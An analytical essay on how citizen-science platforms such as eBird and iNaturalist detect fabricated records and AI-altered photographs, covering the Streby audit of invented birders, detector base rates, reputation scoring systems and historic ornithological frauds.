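A real reference that doesn't support the sentence is harder to catch than an invented one, because someone has to read it. In January 2026 Wiki Education, a charity that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, reported on new articles from its own programmes that a detector had flagged as AI-written. About 7% cited sources that didn't exist, and more than two-thirds contained claims missing from the real sources they cited. If the source is an expensive book or is in a language few reviewers read, the claim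 may stay up for a long time.

Invented material can also get into the publications themselves. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that a freelance writer had prepared with AI, and ten of its fifteen books didn't exist. An editor who cited the list for one of the invented books would have followed the rule and still added a falsehood. Other editors could have discovered the mistake by searching for the book, but they might have no similar way to check a false statement about a minor politician's career.

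### When the source is the best evidence left

The checks at Minab worked because the strike left traces that people could compare with the video, such as damaged buildings visible from space. A rare bird in a marsh leaves almost no trace, so the reviewer has to rely on the photograph and whatever they know about the person who sent it.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a particular rare bird has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and someone who sees it gets a photograph half the time. If the bird isn't there, an unknown reporter who can fake a photograph does so 1 time in 100.

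If only 5% of people can fake a photograph, the chance of a fake from an unknown reporter is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. A photograph then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.0005 = 1,000, which raises the odds to 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50%. If everyone can fake one, the chance of a fake rises to 0.01, the likelihood ratio falls to 50, and the reviewer should be only about 5% sure.

Now suppose the reviewer knows that the reporter is much more honest and would fake a photograph only 1 time in 10,000, even with the tools. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000, so the reviewer can still be about 83% sure.

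| Reporter | Belief when 5% can fake a photograph | Belief when everyone can |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 50% | 5% |
| Known to be honest | 99% | 83% |

In both columns the honest reporter's odds are 100 times better than the stranger's. That advantage matters more when fabrication is easy because it is more likely to change the reviewer's decision. For example, suppose a less unusual bird has prior odds of 1 to 99, and the reviewer accepts any record that is at least 90% likely to be true. When few people could fake photographs, the reviewer would have accepted one from either reporter, since the record would have been 91% likely to be true if it came from the stranger and 99.9% if it came from the honest reporter. When everyone can fake them, those probabilities fall to 34% and 98%, so the decision depends on who sent the photograph.

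This works only if the reputation tracks honesty, and many reputations mainly track something else. Hundreds of correct records of common birds show that a birder can identify birds, but they are weak evidence of honesty because the birder had little reason to cheat. The letters of the Admiralty code have the same weakness, because they reflect how often a source was right without separating lies from mistakes. Kelly and colleagues mention the researcher Icard's alternative, which grades sources as honest, imprecise or dishonest. This distinction matters because checking the identification can catch an imprecise birder's mistakes but may not catch a dishonest birder's fabricated picture.

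Even a few undeserved reputations for honesty can make a photograph much weaker evidence. If one in ten of the reporters whom reviewers consider honest is as willing to fake a photograph as a stranger, the average chance of a fake from this group rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. The reviewer's confidence that the rare bird sighting is real then falls from 83% to about 31%.

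## Plausibility and the limits of expert review

Most reports enter eBird or iNaturalist before anyone has considered whether the reporter is honest. Volunteers can't investigate millions of contributors, so both sites first check whether a report is plausible. This works well against mistakes, because a confused birder often names a species that doesn't live nearby, but less well against forgers, who can look up the local species.

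### Filters, reviewers and research grade

An eBird filter sets the largest number of each species that a birder could plausibly report in a region at a given time of year. The limit is zero for birds that shouldn't be there. Streby and three anonymous colleagues (2026), in *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, explain that the limits can change from week to week and that volunteer reviewers adjust them. A report within the limits goes straight into the public database. If a report falls outside them, the birder must confirm the entry and add a note, and the report then joins a queue for a reviewer. The reviewer can email the birder with questions or decide without asking any. The Cornell Lab told Streby's university that about 94% of submissions fall within the limits.

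iNaturalist relies on other users instead. Its two-thirds rule for research grade applies only to wild organisms and needs at least one identifier besides the reporter. The identifiers are judging which species the picture shows. If someone uploads a stolen photograph of a moth and the moth is easy to recognise, the identifiers will agree and they will be right about the moth.

Users can also vote on whether the evidence accurately depicts the organism and the scene. Under iNaturalist's editing rules, a record that fails this vote drops to "casual" grade, which keeps it out of research databases. But someone has to become suspicious first, and one participant in the site's forum thread *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* reported seeing many blatantly stolen photographs collect several identifications before anyone investigated.

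Some identifiers do look further. Another participant in the same thread described investigating any morel reported in October, unless it belongs to one of the two species that fruit then. If something looks odd, this person checks the account's other records for contradictions, such as observations from two distant places on the same afternoon. These checks still test plausibility, but a forger has to pass many of them at once.

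Plausibility separates true reports from honest mistakes better than it separates them from fabrications. Suppose 94% of true reports fall within a filter's limits, compared with 60% of honest mistakes. The likelihood ratio of truth to error is then 0.94 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.6, for a report within the limits and 0.06 ÷ 0.4, or 0.15, for one outside them, so the filter is good at picking out reports that deserve a second look. But a forger who copies other people's recent checklists stays within the limits every time. Against that forger, the ratio for a report within the limits is 0.94 ÷ 1, so passing the filter is no evidence that the report is true.

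### An audit with 196 invented birders

Henry Streby, an ecologist at the University of Toledo in Ohio, and his colleagues tested eBird by submitting made-up sightings. In December 2016 and January 2017 they opened 200 accounts, four for each US state. They later dropped Hawaii because it was hard to think of a surprising but plausible bird there, leaving 196 accounts. They also wanted to know whether reviewers treated people differently by gender or race, so they chose names that people tend to associate with men or women and with Black or white Americans.

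The team gave each invented birder a life list of 50 to 100 common species and submitted four to six ordinary checklists from each account over the following months. Without visiting the sites, they built each checklist by copying about three-quarters of the species from a recent one for a popular site near the state's largest city, along with details such as the length of the outing.

In April or May 2017, each invented birder also reported one bird just outside the filter's limits. One was a Fox Sparrow in Delaware County, Ohio, on 9 May, when the filter allowed the species only until the first week of that month. The team filled in the compulsory note with one of four stock phrases, such as "Saw Clearly". If a reviewer emailed, the team replied that the bird had been close or in view for a minute or two, and added a brief description adapted from a Cornell website. They checked each record's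 status in October 2017, October 2018 and January 2020, and then deleted all the records.

In total they submitted 19,491 invented sightings on 1,188 checklists. Of these, 19,296 were "expected", meaning within the filter's limits, and 195 were "unexpected". (One invented birder's surprise didn't count because the team had entered the wrong state.)

| Invented sightings | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
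| Expected | 19,295 | All accepted |
| Unexpected | 27 | Accepted within two months, with no questions |
| Unexpected | 66 | Never appeared in the public database |
| Excluded (102 unexpected, 1 expected) | 103 | Results withheld |

eBird accepted 100% of the expected sightings in the analysis and 29% of the unexpected ones (27 of 93). The 29% figure depends heavily on the exclusions.

### The missing half

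Streby and colleagues, giving their side of the dispute, attribute the exclusions to the university's institutional review board, the committee that oversees research on people. They had argued that the project didn't need the board's approval because they collected no information about the reviewers, and they report that the board's own analysts agreed. They write that after Cornell complained, the board ordered Streby to destroy any data gathered after the team had sent an email as part of eBird's review process. In the preprint's first version, they date the complaint to 2019 and describe seven years of investigation, arbitration and appeals, which would explain why results from 2017 appeared only in August 2026.

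If the order was applied as described, the 102 missing records are those in which a reviewer asked a question and got an answer. The exclusions would then have removed the cases that show how reviewers respond to a forger with a prepared explanation, and the 29% would cover only the records that nobody asked about.

The missing records also leave the overall acceptance rate very uncertain. eBird would have accepted 27 of the 195 unexpected sightings (14%) if reviewers had rejected all 102, and 129 (66%) if they had accepted them all.

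"Rejected" also doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer had doubts. Streby and colleagues report that 34% of the unexpected sightings received no apparent scrutiny in the following months, and that nothing changed over the next two years. They couldn't tell a record that a reviewer had turned down from one that nobody had opened. If the 34% refers to all 195 unexpected sightings, it comes to 66 records, exactly the number that never appeared. If it refers to the 93 in the analysis, it comes to about 32, roughly half that number. Either way, many of the fakes probably stayed hidden only because eBird hides flagged records until somebody approves them.

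### Did the filters work?

Streby and colleagues argue that eBird's checks suffer from "near-total confirmation bias" and that the database mostly reflects what its managers already believed about where birds live. If a species spreads into a new area, reviewers may reject true reports until someone changes the filter. The filter will also keep accepting mistaken reports from areas the species has left.

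In a comment on the preprint's page, Alexander Lin-Moore replied that eBird had worked as its managers designed it to, since it kept out most of the fakes that triggered its filter. He added that eleven pages of discussion rested on four numbers: how many expected and unexpected sightings the team submitted, and what share of each eBird rejected. He said the team could have looked for real changes in birds' ranges and compared eBird with other data, but drew hypothetical diagrams instead. He also objected that the team deceived volunteers about the sightings and the people reporting them, when it could have asked eBird's staff or reviewers how the process works. Streby answered that people with close ties to eBird were blaming the team for reporting a problem and had misread the study's intent. He also thanked eBird reviewers who had written to suggest improvements.

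Lin-Moore is right about the larger conclusions. The abstract says eBird accepts between 0% and 29% of true but unexpected observations, yet the team never submitted a true one. They assumed reviewers would treat a real sighting the same way as an invented one with a two-word note. A birder who has seen an out-of-season sparrow can often supply a photograph or a much better description, or tell other birders where to find it. Also, a reviewer who rejects a sighting that never happened has made the correct decision, whatever the reason.

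His defence of the filters is weaker against fabrication. Of the 19,388 fakes in the analysis, 19,322 (99.7%) entered the database. eBird's managers could fairly reply that checking common birds would be a poor use of time. If 99% of robin reports are true, a reviewer would have to check about a hundred to find a false one. Most would come without a photograph, so the reviewer would have almost nothing to examine.

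The complaint about deception is harder to settle. The team limited the harm by leaving out bird counts, spreading the unexpected records over many species and places, and deleting everything at the end. But the false records stayed in a public scientific database for more than two years, and volunteers spent time on the unexpected ones without agreeing to take part. Telling the reviewers in advance would have ruined the test. As a compromise, the team could have sought permission from the Cornell Lab without warning individual reviewers, although the Lab might have refused.

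### What the audit says about forgers

Streby and colleagues' study of bias was also one of the few large tests of deliberate fabrication. It took place before good image generators existed, but copying a stranger's checklist was enough. Apparently no one noticed that 196 new accounts were reporting from only a few internet addresses.

A single false report of a common bird gains its maker very little, but many such reports can help a birder climb the rankings or help someone build an innocent-looking history. Some eBird analyses estimate a birder's expertise partly from the number of species on their checklists, so copied checklists could make a forger look skilled.

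The most serious risk is false reports of birds that have disappeared from an area but that the filter still accepts there. Streby and colleagues give the example of an imaginary town that has lost its Northern Cardinals, where mistaken reports keep the species on the map. A campaigner could do the same on purpose. If a protected bird stopped nesting in a marsh last year, invented sightings this spring would look normal, just as a false report of hail looks plausible when radar already shows a storm.

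The audit is much less informative about spectacular fakes. Its surprising records were only slightly out of place or season, and none came with a photograph. Reviewers presumably look harder at the first record of a species for a whole state. But the team's stock replies were poor, such as "It had a tiny body and a golden crown." A language model can now write a page of convincing field notes that mention the light, the distance and the similar species ruled out. The excluded records might have helped to show whether reviewers would see through such notes.

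### Honest reporters with false photographs

When a reviewer does ask for evidence, a photograph is usually the best a birder can offer, but AI editing has made even an honest birder's photograph less reliable. Lees and colleagues turned an oriole into a blackbird as a demonstration, and the same thing seems to have happened by accident. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* separately describes an iNaturalist user who innocently touched up a picture in the same way and produced what would have been Brazil's first Red-winged Blackbird. Someone caught the mistake, and the site hid the image. The press accounts of an actual false sighting therefore appear to be correct.

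Guokr's *"国家级新纪录"，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), a Chinese popular-science article about the case, describes some informal experiments. The writer asked two AI tools to make a blurred photograph of a Black Kite clearer. The bird was seen from behind, with its head out of view, and both tools added a head. The result looked like a kite seen from below but lacked the pale patches a kite has under its wings. The writer then asked for a better view of the eye in a photograph of a bulbul, a common Asian songbird. One tool made the iris yellow and another made it red, although the real colour is dark brown. Naming the species in the request improved the eye, but the tool then extended the red patch under the tail down to the legs.

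Lees and colleagues suggest that uneven training data may explain the blackbird, according to Guokr. Red-winged Blackbirds are numerous, colourful and easy to photograph in the United States and Canada, but there are far fewer pictures of Epaulet Orioles from the rainforests of northern South America. When a photograph is ambiguous, the software may add features of the bird that appears more often in its training data.

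If so, plausibility checks will catch the most dramatic errors and miss the ordinary ones. A North American blackbird in central Brazil stands out. But many sparrows have a dark facial stripe like the one AI added to eBird's Grasshopper Sparrow, so a reviewer could mistake that bird for another species that lives in the same fields. eBird warns that its curators could find that edit very hard to detect. The birder might be fooled too and would then defend the record in good faith if asked, so a reputation for honesty gives no protection against this kind of false evidence.

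False pictures can also affect later identifications. Cornell uses eBird photographs to train Merlin, an app that suggests which bird a user has seen. Hawking (2026) points out in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?* that bad images could make the app less accurate, leading well-meaning beginners to submit more mistakes. A few hundred bad pictures are unlikely to do much harm to the archive as a whole, but they could matter for a species with only a few dozen photographs.

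### How common are they?

The Next Web reports that Lees and colleagues found several hundred suspect images on iNaturalist, Brazil's WikiAves and the Macaulay Library, which stores eBird's media. About 1,400 images on iNaturalist carry an AI flag, or about one in every 436,000. Hawking quotes the researchers as writing that "some or even many such images may go undetected".

The economist Xinming Du tried to avoid this problem in *Assistive AI and Data Manipulation in Citizen Science* by looking for improbable records instead of suspicious pictures. Participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* quote the main results, which concern eBird in Brazil. Reports of rare species in places with unsuitable habitat rose by about 22% after what Du calls the AI boom, while the share of them that eBird flagged for review fell by 9.7 percentage points. No Harpy Eagles, which depend on continuous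 rainforest, were recorded between 2017 and 2020 in municipalities with less than 5% forest cover. Records then appeared in parts of Maranhão and Piauí with less than 2%. New pairings of a rare species with a sparsely forested municipality rose from 262 a year in 2017–2020 to 315 a year in 2021–2025.

The rise may be real, but AI-made photographs are a doubtful explanation. Du's later period starts in 2021, a year or more before convincing image generators were widely available. Other participants pointed out that eBird might have gained many inexperienced users after the pandemic, or that beginners might be trusting identification apps too much. An eBird reviewer in Brazil offered another explanation. Visiting birders often start a checklist at their hotel and leave it running all day while they drive from forest to forest, so eBird places every bird at the hotel. If the filter never flagged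 these records, nobody needed a fake photograph to get them accepted. A better test would count how many of the improbable records have photographs and examine those photographs for signs of AI.

If the figures are right, they suggest that the filters are too coarse. A filter that covers a large region can accept a reported eagle sighting in a deforested municipality because the species lives in a forest elsewhere in the region.

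### Who can spot an AI image

Experts have exposed several fakes by noticing bad anatomy. In November 2025, a fake picture of a Willow Tit, a bird that is extremely rare in north-east Scotland, appeared on a Scottish birding site. Lees noticed that its feet and beak were deformed, but told Ryan that the picture was almost convincing enough to fool some ornithologists.

The first of Anderson's AI-generated mantises had the same weakness, but the second was much more convincing. It was supposedly from a forest in Malaysia and looked like a real dead leaf mantis, one of a group of insects that resemble withered leaves. Anderson noticed that the head, the antennae and the pattern on the body matched no species he knew. He has made more than 26,000 identifications on the site, and few others could have noticed this. A new species would also have an unfamiliar pattern, so a less confident expert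 might have mistaken the fake for a discovery.

Participants in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* objected that Anderson had published his warning in a journal he appears to run himself, and that one observation is no evidence of a widespread problem. That is fair, and a second observation doesn't change that much. But the two images are good evidence of what a forger can now make.

All these examples are fakes that somebody caught, so they can't show how many others got past the same experts. Lees and colleagues, who know the field well, say their altered oriole "would be expected to fool" both expert ornithologists and image-recognition software, but they did not test this prediction. A proper test would give reviewers a mix of real, edited and fully generated pictures of the same species without telling them the proportions. It would also need to include the date, place and account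 history, because reviewers use these in practice.

When fakes are rare, detection software can flag far more genuine images than fake ones. Suppose one in 10,000 of iNaturalist's 610 million images is fake, and a detector catches 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of real pictures. It would catch about 55,000 fakes but also flag 6.1 million genuine photographs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. At 30 seconds each, people would need about 51,000 hours to check every flagged image.

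The same detector would be far more useful on a small group of suspicious records. Among 1,000 photographs of extreme rarities, of which 50 were fake, it would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 10. Reviewers could easily look at 55 pictures. They would still have to decide what counted as fake, since many photographers use AI to reduce noise. eBird allows this at very low levels but warns that even the default setting in many tools can invent detail. A detector that reacts to any trace of AI would flag acceptable photographs too.

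### Rules and penalties

Both platforms now ban AI-generated pictures and treat them differently from real photographs with too much editing. eBird's curators label over-edited photographs "Over-edited" and leave them in public view with a warning about their scientific value. They label a picture "Artificial" if AI made most of it or editing has changed the organism too much for the picture to be reliable. Only the contributor and Cornell staff can then see it. On iNaturalist, any user can flag a picture as "Artificially Generated Content". The site then replaces the picture with a notice and lowers the record to casual grade, according to iNaturalist's *What should I do if I find an artificially generated image*. A weaker flag for excessive manipulation also lowers the grade but leaves the picture visible.

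The penalties allow for honest mistakes. On eBird, a birder who corrects a single bad picture after a curator contacts them faces no further consequences. Someone who collects several "Artificial" labels, or refuses to fix the problem, can have all their checklists and media hidden from the public, the same penalty as for deliberate falsification. On iNaturalist, users usually get one warning before a suspension. A participant in *Article on AI generated image(s) on iNat* explained that many people who post someone else's picture failed to get their own and want to show what they saw. Some may not know that an image they found online came from an AI model.

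This leniency makes sense if most offenders are careless photographers, as the platforms believe, but it also lets a forger try once without penalty. A person caught with one generated picture of a rare bird can say that they only used an "enhance" button, delete the picture and carry on, and the reviewer can rarely disprove it. Asking for the original file would help, because a birder who edited a real photograph should usually still have it. eBird already encourages people to replace an over-edited picture with a less edited version. If the original is missing, a reviewer could leave a rare record unconfirmed without accusing anyone of lying.

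### Reviewers' time

These checks all take volunteers' time, and the audit suggests that eBird was short of it even in 2017. If a third of the unexpected sightings went unexamined when there were 195 fakes across a whole country, a determined forger could cause far longer delays. eBird now holds more than two billion observations. If about 6% of submissions fall outside the limits, reviewers have had about 120 million to consider since 2002, which would take two million hours at one minute each.

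Suppose a reviewer can check 100 flagged records a week and normally receives 80. A forger then adds 40 fakes a week, which costs about $24 at the earlier estimate of 60 cents each. The backlog grows by 20 records a week and passes 1,000 within a year, even if the reviewer never accepts a fake. Two-thirds of the incoming records are honest reports, and the birders who submit them eventually wait months for an answer.

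The effect of a flood of fakes depends on how the site treats unchecked records. eBird keeps them off its public maps, so implausible fakes mainly delay or hide true reports. This could help someone conceal a rare bird's arrival, but it wouldn't get a false record into the database. On Wikipedia, where most edits appear immediately, the same backlog leaves false statements in public view. Hurried reviewers weaken eBird's protection, because approving a plausible record takes one click, while questioning it takes an exchange of emails. In the audit, reviewers approved 27 invented birds without asking any questions.

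If eBird tightened its filters until they flagged 12% of submissions, it would catch more false reports of slightly unusual birds but double the review queue. Recruiting more reviewers would help where suitable people exist, but for many insects, only a few specialists in the world can tell whether an unfamiliar specimen is a new species or a fabrication.

Lees told Ryan that reviewers will probably need software to point out suspicious records. Streby and colleagues say the Cornell Lab has considered using AI to reduce reviewers' workload, but they fear that software trained on eBird's existing records would repeat the biases in those records. That risk is greatest if the software makes the decisions. If it only sorts the queue, a reviewer could start with records that would change a range map or affect a conservation decision, and wait until winter to check less important ones, such as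 a sparrow reported two days late in the season. A reviewer with 1,000 records waiting can also save time by checking the reporter's name first and approving records from birders who have been right before.

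## How past reports become a reputation

A reviewer who approves a record because of the name on it is estimating how reliable that person is. A common way to compute the estimate is the beta rule, which Jøsang and Ismail set out in *The Beta Reputation System* (2002). If other evidence has confirmed *a* of a reporter's past reports and refuted *b* of them, the expected chance that the next one is true is

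(*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 2)

The rule starts by assuming that every level of reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, which is equivalent to giving each newcomer one imaginary confirmed report and one imaginary refuted report. A newcomer therefore scores 0.5, and someone with seven confirmed reports and one refuted report scores 0.8. A short record moves the score less far from 0.5 than a long record with the same accuracy, so eight confirmed reports out of ten give 0.75, while 80 out of 100 give 0.79.

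People change, so Jøsang and Ismail also let old reports fade. Before adding each new report, the program multiplies both totals by a number below 1. If that number is 0.9, the total of confirmed reports can't exceed 10, so a perfect record scores at most 0.92, and one refuted report cuts that to 0.83. Without fading, the same mistake after 98 confirmed reports would lower the score only from 0.99 to 0.98.

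The rule is still in use. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service where AI agents rate the online tools, data sources and other agents they use. Ratings on Cairn lose half their weight every three days. That rate suits web services, which might break tomorrow, better than it would suit birders.

Calculating a reputation from past reports is easy, but deciding which reports count as confirmed is much harder, and communities have settled this in very different ways.

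### WikiTrust and the survival of text

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) describes a system, later named WikiTrust, that bases an author's reputation on how later editors treat their text, without asking anyone for ratings. If one person adds 100 words to an article and someone else then edits it, the program counts how many of the 100 words are still there. The author earns credit in proportion to the share that survives, and can earn it again at each of the next ten versions.

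Counting words misses deletions and rearrangements, so the program also measures whether an edit moved the article closer to the form it took over the next three versions. An edit gets +1 if later editors keep it completely and −1 if they undo it completely. Only undone edits can lower a reputation. Verdicts from editors with higher reputations carry more weight, and by the paper's formula, a verdict from an editor with the highest possible reputation counts about 105 times as much as a newcomer's.

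Adler and de Alfaro ran the program on the history of the French Wikipedia. Measured in words, later editors quickly undid 5.7% of all editing by registered accounts, but 23.9% of the editing by low-reputation accounts. Good edits can also be undone, for example when a news story changes, so seven volunteers judged 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia. They rated as bad 66% of the quickly undone edits by low-reputation accounts and 16% of those by other accounts.

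A count of each account's past edits did almost as well, with 21.6% compared to 23.9%. Adler and de Alfaro thought an edit count would stop working once people knew it mattered, because they would make hundreds of needless edits, perhaps with bots. That is likely, but their own score was also tested on the history of editors who didn't know anyone would compute it.

In Adler and de Alfaro's system, new accounts start close to zero, level with proven vandals. They regretted this but saw no alternative, because otherwise a vandal with a bad score could get a better one by registering again. The beta rule has this weakness, since someone with one confirmed report and four refuted ones scores 0.29 but can return to 0.5 by opening a new account.

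WikiTrust's larger problem is that text can survive because nobody looked at it. If an editor cites an invented page of an obscure book, and ten other people then correct commas elsewhere in the article, the program credits the editor ten times because each of them left the false sentence in place. *Detecting Wikipedia vandalism using WikiTrust* (de Alfaro, Pye and Adler) describes a similar score for the text itself, which rises as several different high-reputation authors revise it. This makes one editor's accidental approval matter less, but the score can still rise without any of them having opened the book.

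### Measuring skill

The expertise scores used with eBird data measure something narrower: how many species a birder would report from a standard outing. *Can Observation Skills of Citizen Scientists Be Estimated Using Species Accumulation Curves?* (Kelling, Johnston and colleagues, 2015) estimated this number for a one-hour outing that started at 7 am on 1 September and covered one kilometre of average habitat. The model adjusted for season, landscape, time of day, distance and group size, and the remaining differences between birders served as the measure of skill.

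The results look sensible. People the researchers knew to be experts always scored in the top quarter. Birders in that quarter reported nearly every species more often, especially birds that are hard to identify or that people mostly find by sound. Adding the score to 120 models of where species live improved 93% of them by one standard measure of accuracy. Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, have since built an index that lets a birder's score fall as well as rise, because hearing fades with age and people start using new identification tools.

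Scientists use these scores to estimate how many birds a person tends to miss. The scores don't affect whether eBird accepts a report. Johnston explains in *Using birdwatcher expertise to make every bird count* that scientists can use them to include a beginner's list without treating every bird missing from it as absent. The model assumes each list is an honest account. Kelling and colleagues left false sightings to eBird's filters and reviewers, and only suggested that people who miss fewer birds probably also misidentify fewer.

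Some projects on Zooniverse, a site where volunteers classify images for researchers, measure volunteers' skill against known answers. In Space Warps, volunteers searched pictures of the sky for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them. The organisers mixed in simulated lenses and pictures known to contain none. A volunteer who marks 90% of the known lenses and 10% of the empty pictures has a likelihood ratio of 9, so each time this person reports a lens, the odds that the picture contains one are multiplied by 9. Someone who clicks at random has a ratio of 1, so their reports leave the odds unchanged. Galaxy Zoo, an earlier project, instead gave more weight to volunteers who tended to agree with the majority. That method needs no planted pictures, but it rewards people for sharing a common mistake.

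### Why iNaturalist counts votes equally

On iNaturalist, a beginner's identification counts as much as that of a specialist who has studied the group of organisms for 40 years. Users have argued about this for years, often comparing the site with iSpot, a similar site that gives some users' identifications more weight than others'. According to *Implement an iSpot style reputation system*, a thread on iNaturalist's forum, iSpot gave designated experts 1,000 points and newcomers 1, and users could gain points when others agreed with their identifications.

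The main argument for weighting votes is that it would make identifications more accurate. On iNaturalist, friends or classmates sometimes confirm each other's wrong identifications, and some users accept the site's AI suggestions without checking them. A professional entomologist in the thread rarely identified insects on the site because so many were already misidentified, and would have identified more if one expert vote could settle an identification.

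Opponents worry more that participants would leave. One participant could recognise a Monarch butterfly perfectly well and found it embarrassing to count for a thousandth as much as somebody else. Another had taken more care over identifications because each one carried full weight. A third summarised earlier staff comments that the site exists mainly to connect people with nature and that accuracy comes second.

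Choosing the experts is difficult too. A former iSpot curator for southern Africa supported weighting but said that the scores there "failed totally" until the curators named experts from outside. The best identifiers got few agreements because hardly anyone else knew enough to agree with them. Academic credentials are a poor substitute, since some amateurs know more than the people who publish. In *That 'reputation' problem*, a thread on iSpot's forum, a user complained that experts in one very small field outvoted others on subjects they knew less about.

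A ratio of 1,000 to 1 also looks far too steep. Suppose a photograph could show either of two equally likely species. An expert who is right 98% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49, and a beginner who is right 70% of the time has one of 0.70 ÷ 0.30 = 2.3. Three beginners who agree have a combined ratio of 12.7, four have about 30 and five have 69, so the expert should count for between four and five beginners if the beginners make their mistakes independently. On iNaturalist, where more than two-thirds of the identifiers have to agree, three beginners are enough to outvote the expert. Beginners who all accepted the same AI suggestion should count as one.

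Equal voting has worked fairly well in practice. Scott Loarie, iNaturalist's co-director, told users in *research grade*, a thread started by Russo (2018), that about 2.5% of research-grade records were wrong in most of the groups his team had examined. Loarie was still attracted to an "earned reputation" model that estimates each identifier's skill and each record's risk of error together. Such a model could pick out doubtful records without making every user wait for more votes, but it would not detect a stolen photograph that everyone identifies correctly.

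### Ninety-eight sightings that nobody checked

Every score described so far measures competence (how often a person gets things right when trying to) rather than honesty (whether the person is trying). In the eBird audit, Streby and colleagues got 19,295 invented but ordinary sightings into the database from 196 accounts, or about 98 each. If acceptance counts as confirmation, the beta rule gives each of these imaginary birders (98 + 1) / (98 + 2) = 0.99, the same score as an honest expert with 98 accepted sightings.

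If unchecked reports don't count, both score 0.5. That reflects the evidence more fairly, but the reviewer learns nothing about the expert from it.

The 98 acceptances are not evidence of honesty, because eBird accepts nearly every ordinary sighting, true or invented. Suppose instead that reviewers never reject a true report and that a quick glance exposes 1% of invented ones. Someone who invents every report would still pass 98 glances 37% of the time, so passing them all gives a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 (1 ÷ 0.37) in favour of honesty. Passing a single thorough check that exposes 90% of invented reports gives a ratio of 10.

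A better record would score competence and honesty separately. Reviewers could count every checked identification towards competence, but count towards honesty only the checked reports that gave the person some reason to cheat. A birder with 98 confirmed robins and sparrows and two confirmed rarities would then score 0.99 for competence but 0.75 for honesty, because only the rarities gave the birder a reason to cheat. Few birders would ever build a long honesty record, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows about most people's honesty.

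A fabrication should also count more heavily than a mistake. Under the plain beta rule, a reporter with 98 confirmed reports and one proven fabrication still scores 0.98, but no sensible reviewer would trust that person's next report of a rarity that much. Jøsang and Ismail allow some feedback to carry more weight than the rest. If a fabrication counts as 50 refuted reports, the score falls to 0.66. The Spotter Network is stricter and permanently removes a reporter for one bogus report.

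### Experts who forged records

Two famous frauds in ornithology involved correctly identified birds. The Hastings Rarities were several hundred records of rare birds from around Hastings, on the south coast of England, between 1892 and 1930. Most of the records came with a dead bird, and many of the birds had passed through the shop of George Bristow, a local taxidermist. Respected ornithologists examined the bodies, identified them and vouched for them in print, but they couldn't check where the birds had died.

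In 1962 Max Nicholson and James Ferguson-Lees rejected the Hastings records in an article in the journal *British Birds*. In the same issue the statistician John Nelder compared Hastings with neighbouring areas and with later decades, and found that it had produced far too many rarities. The usual explanation is that someone imported the birds on ice and sold them to collectors as local. Bristow had died in 1947, and the ornithologist James Harrison later wrote a book in his defence. The decision removed 29 species and subspecies from the British list, many of which have since turned up in Britain, and it probably threw out some genuine records along with the false ones.

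Richard Meinertzhagen, a British army officer who died in 1967, was one of the best-known ornithologists of his time. He stole specimens from museums and relabelled them with false places and dates. The Natural History Museum in London once banned him from its bird room for taking specimens without permission, yet it later accepted his collection of about 20,000 birds. Every collector stuffs a bird a little differently, and in 1993 the ornithologist Alan Knox showed that some of Meinertzhagen's redpolls, which are small finches, matched the work of other collectors. Pamela Rasmussen and Robert Prŷs-Jones later examined many more of the specimens, some with X-rays.

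One of the false labels misled scientists about the Forest Owlet, a species that many feared was extinct. Meinertzhagen claimed to have collected one in Gujarat, in western India, in 1914. Rasmussen and Nigel Collar found that another collector had shot the bird in the 1880s and that Meinertzhagen had restuffed it. Rasmussen and two companions disregarded his record, searched places where the older specimens came from, and found living owlets in 1997.

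Meinertzhagen and the ornithologists who vouched for the Hastings birds would have scored highly in a system based on correct identifications. Expertise even helped Meinertzhagen deceive other experts, because he knew which false locations they would believe. Investigators exposed both frauds decades later, by looking for patterns across hundreds of records or by re-examining specimens. They could re-examine Meinertzhagen's birds because museums had kept them. An ordinary eBird sighting leaves no specimen, although the database makes comparisons like Nelder's much easier.

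### Limiting the harm a score can do

A community that can't tell which good records belong to forgers can still limit the damage a forger can do with one. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises a method called the influence limiter. Resnick and Sami designed it for software that recommends films or articles from other people's ratings, but it would work the same way for a program that predicts whether a species is present at a site.

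The program records its prediction just before and just after each report. Once the truth is known, it calculates how far the report moved the prediction towards the truth or away from it. The reporter's allowance grows if the report improved the prediction and shrinks if the report made it worse. Before using the person's next report, the program scales down its influence so that even in the worst case, the damage can't exceed the remaining allowance.

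Every new account needs a small amount of influence, or no one could ever gain more. The community chooses the number of false accounts it wants to withstand, *n*, and the total damage it will tolerate, *c*. Each new account starts with *c*/*n* influence. Under some technical assumptions about the attack, an attacker with up to *n* accounts can never do more than *c* net damage, regardless of the order in which reports arrive. This limit holds even if most reporters are dishonest. People also have no reason to distort their reports, because accurate ones gain them the most influence.

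Let *n* be 100 and *c* be 1 unit of error, so a newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.01. For simplicity, assume that a false report with full influence adds 1 unit of error, a surprising true report with full influence removes half a unit, and both effects shrink in proportion to influence. The newcomer's first report gets 1% of full influence. Each surprising true report then increases the allowance by 50%, and after 12 of them the newcomer has full influence.

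Ordinary sightings barely raise the allowance, because the program already predicted them. If a robin report with full influence would reduce the error by only 0.002 units, 98 such reports raise the allowance from 0.01 to about 0.012. The influence limiter therefore gives the imaginary birders in the audit very little influence, even if it wrongly counts their robin reports as confirmed.

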